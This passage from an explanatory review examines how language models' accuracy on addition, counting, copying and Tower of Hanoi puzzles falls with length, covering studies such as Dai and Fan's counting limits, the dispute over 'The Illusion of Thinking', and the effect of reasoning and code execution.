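Close carry errors behave more like independent events. In a random sum, the digits in about a fifth of the columns add up to 9 or 10. A model that gets 1% of these columns wrong will get about 96% of 20-digit sums right, but only 82% of 100-digit sums.

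To test whether the errors are independent, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 such columns and recorded how many the model got right before its first close carry error. The results were close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors in the last of these columns. The test doesn't show whether the error rate stays constant as numbers get longer, because all the sums had the same number of these columns. Estimating the rate separately at 20, 50 and 100 digits would test this.

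### Telling accumulating errors from a boundary

If a model makes a mistake at each step with the same probability $p$ at any length, its accuracy after $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. Accuracy falls to 0.8 after $\ln 0.8 / \ln(1-p)$ steps and to 0.2 after $\ln 0.2 / \ln(1-p)$ steps. The ratio between these two lengths is

$$\frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln 0.8} \approx 7.2$$

If a model with a constant error rate per step gets 80% of 100-step problems right, it will still get 20% right at about 720 steps. The ratio between these two lengths, about 7.2, is the same whatever the error rate. A much faster fall in accuracy means either that individual steps have become less reliable or that the number of steps grows faster than the measure of length.

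Counting is the clearest example of a faster fall. Dai and Fan gave each model a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. They started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length. They set the limit at the length that best separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones, rather than at the first mistake, which was usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake.

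The limits set by wrong answers were at most 627 items, with a median of 50. The table shows some of the limits for models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
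| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Newer models did not always count further. Claude Opus 5, for example, had a much lower limit than Claude Opus 4.6.

To measure how quickly accuracy fell, Dai and Fan tested ten models five more times around their limits. Accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a span of about a tenth of the model's limit, though the span ranged from 5% to 43%. GPT-5 was about 80% accurate at 98 items and 20% accurate at 107. With a constant error rate per item, its accuracy would not have fallen to 20% until about 700 items, so accumulating errors can't explain the collapse.

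The wrong answers beyond the limit also followed a pattern. In one test of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of 47 such answers were exactly 100 too low. The model had lost track of the hundreds but not of the last digit. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, on sequences of up to 479 items.

Even a sharp boundary doesn't prove a failure of length generalization, because nobody outside the companies that make the models knows how many items the models learned to count in training. The limit also depends on how the sequence is written. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models still accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the limit. Repeated tests of the same model sometimes differed by 20–30%,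 so small differences between models are not meaningful.

### When reasoning helps

Dai and Fan compared how far 77 models could count with reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although a typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. The output limit cut off 16 models during reasoning. Allowing these models four times as many tokens raised the median change across all 77 to only one item, though 10 of the 16 still reached no clear counting limit.

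Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical. A model can write "40 so far" in its scratchpad, but nothing in the input shows which item was the fortieth. In tasks where each item is different, a note can refer to a particular item. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 items with reasoning on, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another. When models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised the limit for 12 of 13 models, and the median increase across all 13 was a factor of 4.6.

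The written reasoning supports this explanation. Some models copied the sequence into the scratchpad and counted their own copy, which had a different length from the original. But in 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the final number did not follow from the written reasoning.

Altabaa and colleagues tested large language models on most of the same tasks as their small transformers, including parity, majority, bracket strings and finding a path in a graph. In the main experiment, published in October 2026, they turned reasoning off and tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained three solved examples of size 12. The test sizes ranged from 8 to 128, with 128 questions at each size. They counted a task as solved if at least one model reached 90% normalized accuracy at size 128.

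Without reasoning, the models solved only the simplest searches, such as checking whether every bit is a one or whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed on majority, which the small transformers had learned and generalized to longer inputs. The small transformers had failed to find an edge when they received feedback only on the final answer. Success in a small transformer therefore does not reliably predict what a commercial model can do in a single pass.

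The seven theories that predict from the task whether a transformer will succeed did not work well here. C-RASP, the best of them, correctly predicted 12 of the 17 results. But the models failed on 15 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, except bracket strings, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three named positions are all ones. The answer format probably caused the failure on brackets, because the model had to list every legal next symbol after each bracket, which means 257 lists for 128 pairs.

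Binary addition shows how an output limit can distort the results. GPT-5 ran out of tokens before finishing between 3% and 25% of its replies, depending on the format of the numbers in the question. This happened most often at medium sizes, so accuracy did not fall steadily with length in three of the four formats. Excluding incomplete replies would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some sizes, but GPT-5 would still have failed the task at size 128.

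### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were also central to a dispute about whether reasoning models can solve large puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In every kind of puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

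Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests were unfair. A Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so a complete list of moves for a large puzzle doesn't fit within the output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the test still counted failures to solve them as mistakes.

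The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and it invalidates the results for those puzzles. Output limits explain less of the models' failure, because the models had already failed by about ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the list needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed.

Another explanation is that errors accumulate. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes accuracy fall steeply as disks are added. The table assumes one error per 1,000 moves.

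| Disks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Solutions with no errors | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The number of moves must still grow by a factor of 7.2 for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%, but adding fewer than three disks achieves this. A steep fall on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks is therefore not evidence of a boundary. Plotting accuracy against the number of moves would be a better test.

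The number of moves only partly explains the models' failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 31 moves but failed on a solvable river-crossing puzzle that took only 11. Its error rate per move must therefore have differed greatly between the two puzzles. A constant error rate per move also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles.

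Later tests supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in shorter stages, which reduced the problem of output length. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. But when the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

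In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy and the current arrangement of disks, asked for one move at a time, and removed errors by voting between repeated answers. This shows that a language model can be part of a system that works reliably over very many steps, but not that a model could plan the solution and keep track of the disks in one long reply.

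### Copying when the length stays the same

Copying requires no planning, but current models still make mistakes on long strings. In July 2026, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings that used only two distinct symbols and were between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long, well within the models' context windows. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy on the longer ones was often far below 50%.

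Accumulating errors could explain those figures on their own. At one error per 1,000 symbols, a model would copy 37% of 1,000-symbol strings correctly and 2% of 4,000-symbol strings. But Wen and colleagues deliberately made many of the strings repetitive. One method starts with a single symbol and repeatedly joins two copies of the string with a random symbol between them. The string 0 might become 010 and then 0100010.

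A second experiment separated the effect of repetition from that of length. Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then changed some of the symbols in each string at random. All three models were less accurate on strings with fewer changes, where more of the repetition remained. Neither length nor a constant error rate per symbol can explain this difference. The result fits the shortcut in which a model finds its place by matching the last few tokens.

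The same models also made mistakes on a more practical task, which was to turn a list of measurements, some of them from repeating waves, into a Python list. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still made copying errors after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on two-symbol strings.

### What code execution repairs

A model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations itself. It can write a short program in Python, which adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro access to code execution, it became the only model in their test whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers got longer. It still made some errors because it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

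Code execution helps with long lists of moves because a program can stay short however many moves it prints. Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution to a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves, and reported that they did this well. Writing the program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, but not that it can carry out every step without a mistake.

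The model may also have to copy the input into the program or tool call, which can introduce errors before the calculation starts. Dai and Fan asked two models to pass a sequence of identical items to a tool unchanged. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied reliably up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond these lengths, Gemini's copies were 50 to 200 items too short, while Claude's were up to 475 items too long. A program that correctly counts the items in such a copy will still return the wrong count for the original sequence.

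The solution is to store the input in a file or variable and have the program read it from there, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the data. The model must still choose to use the tool, write a correct program and report the result accurately. A tester can check each step separately and run the program on inputs far longer than the model could process by itself.
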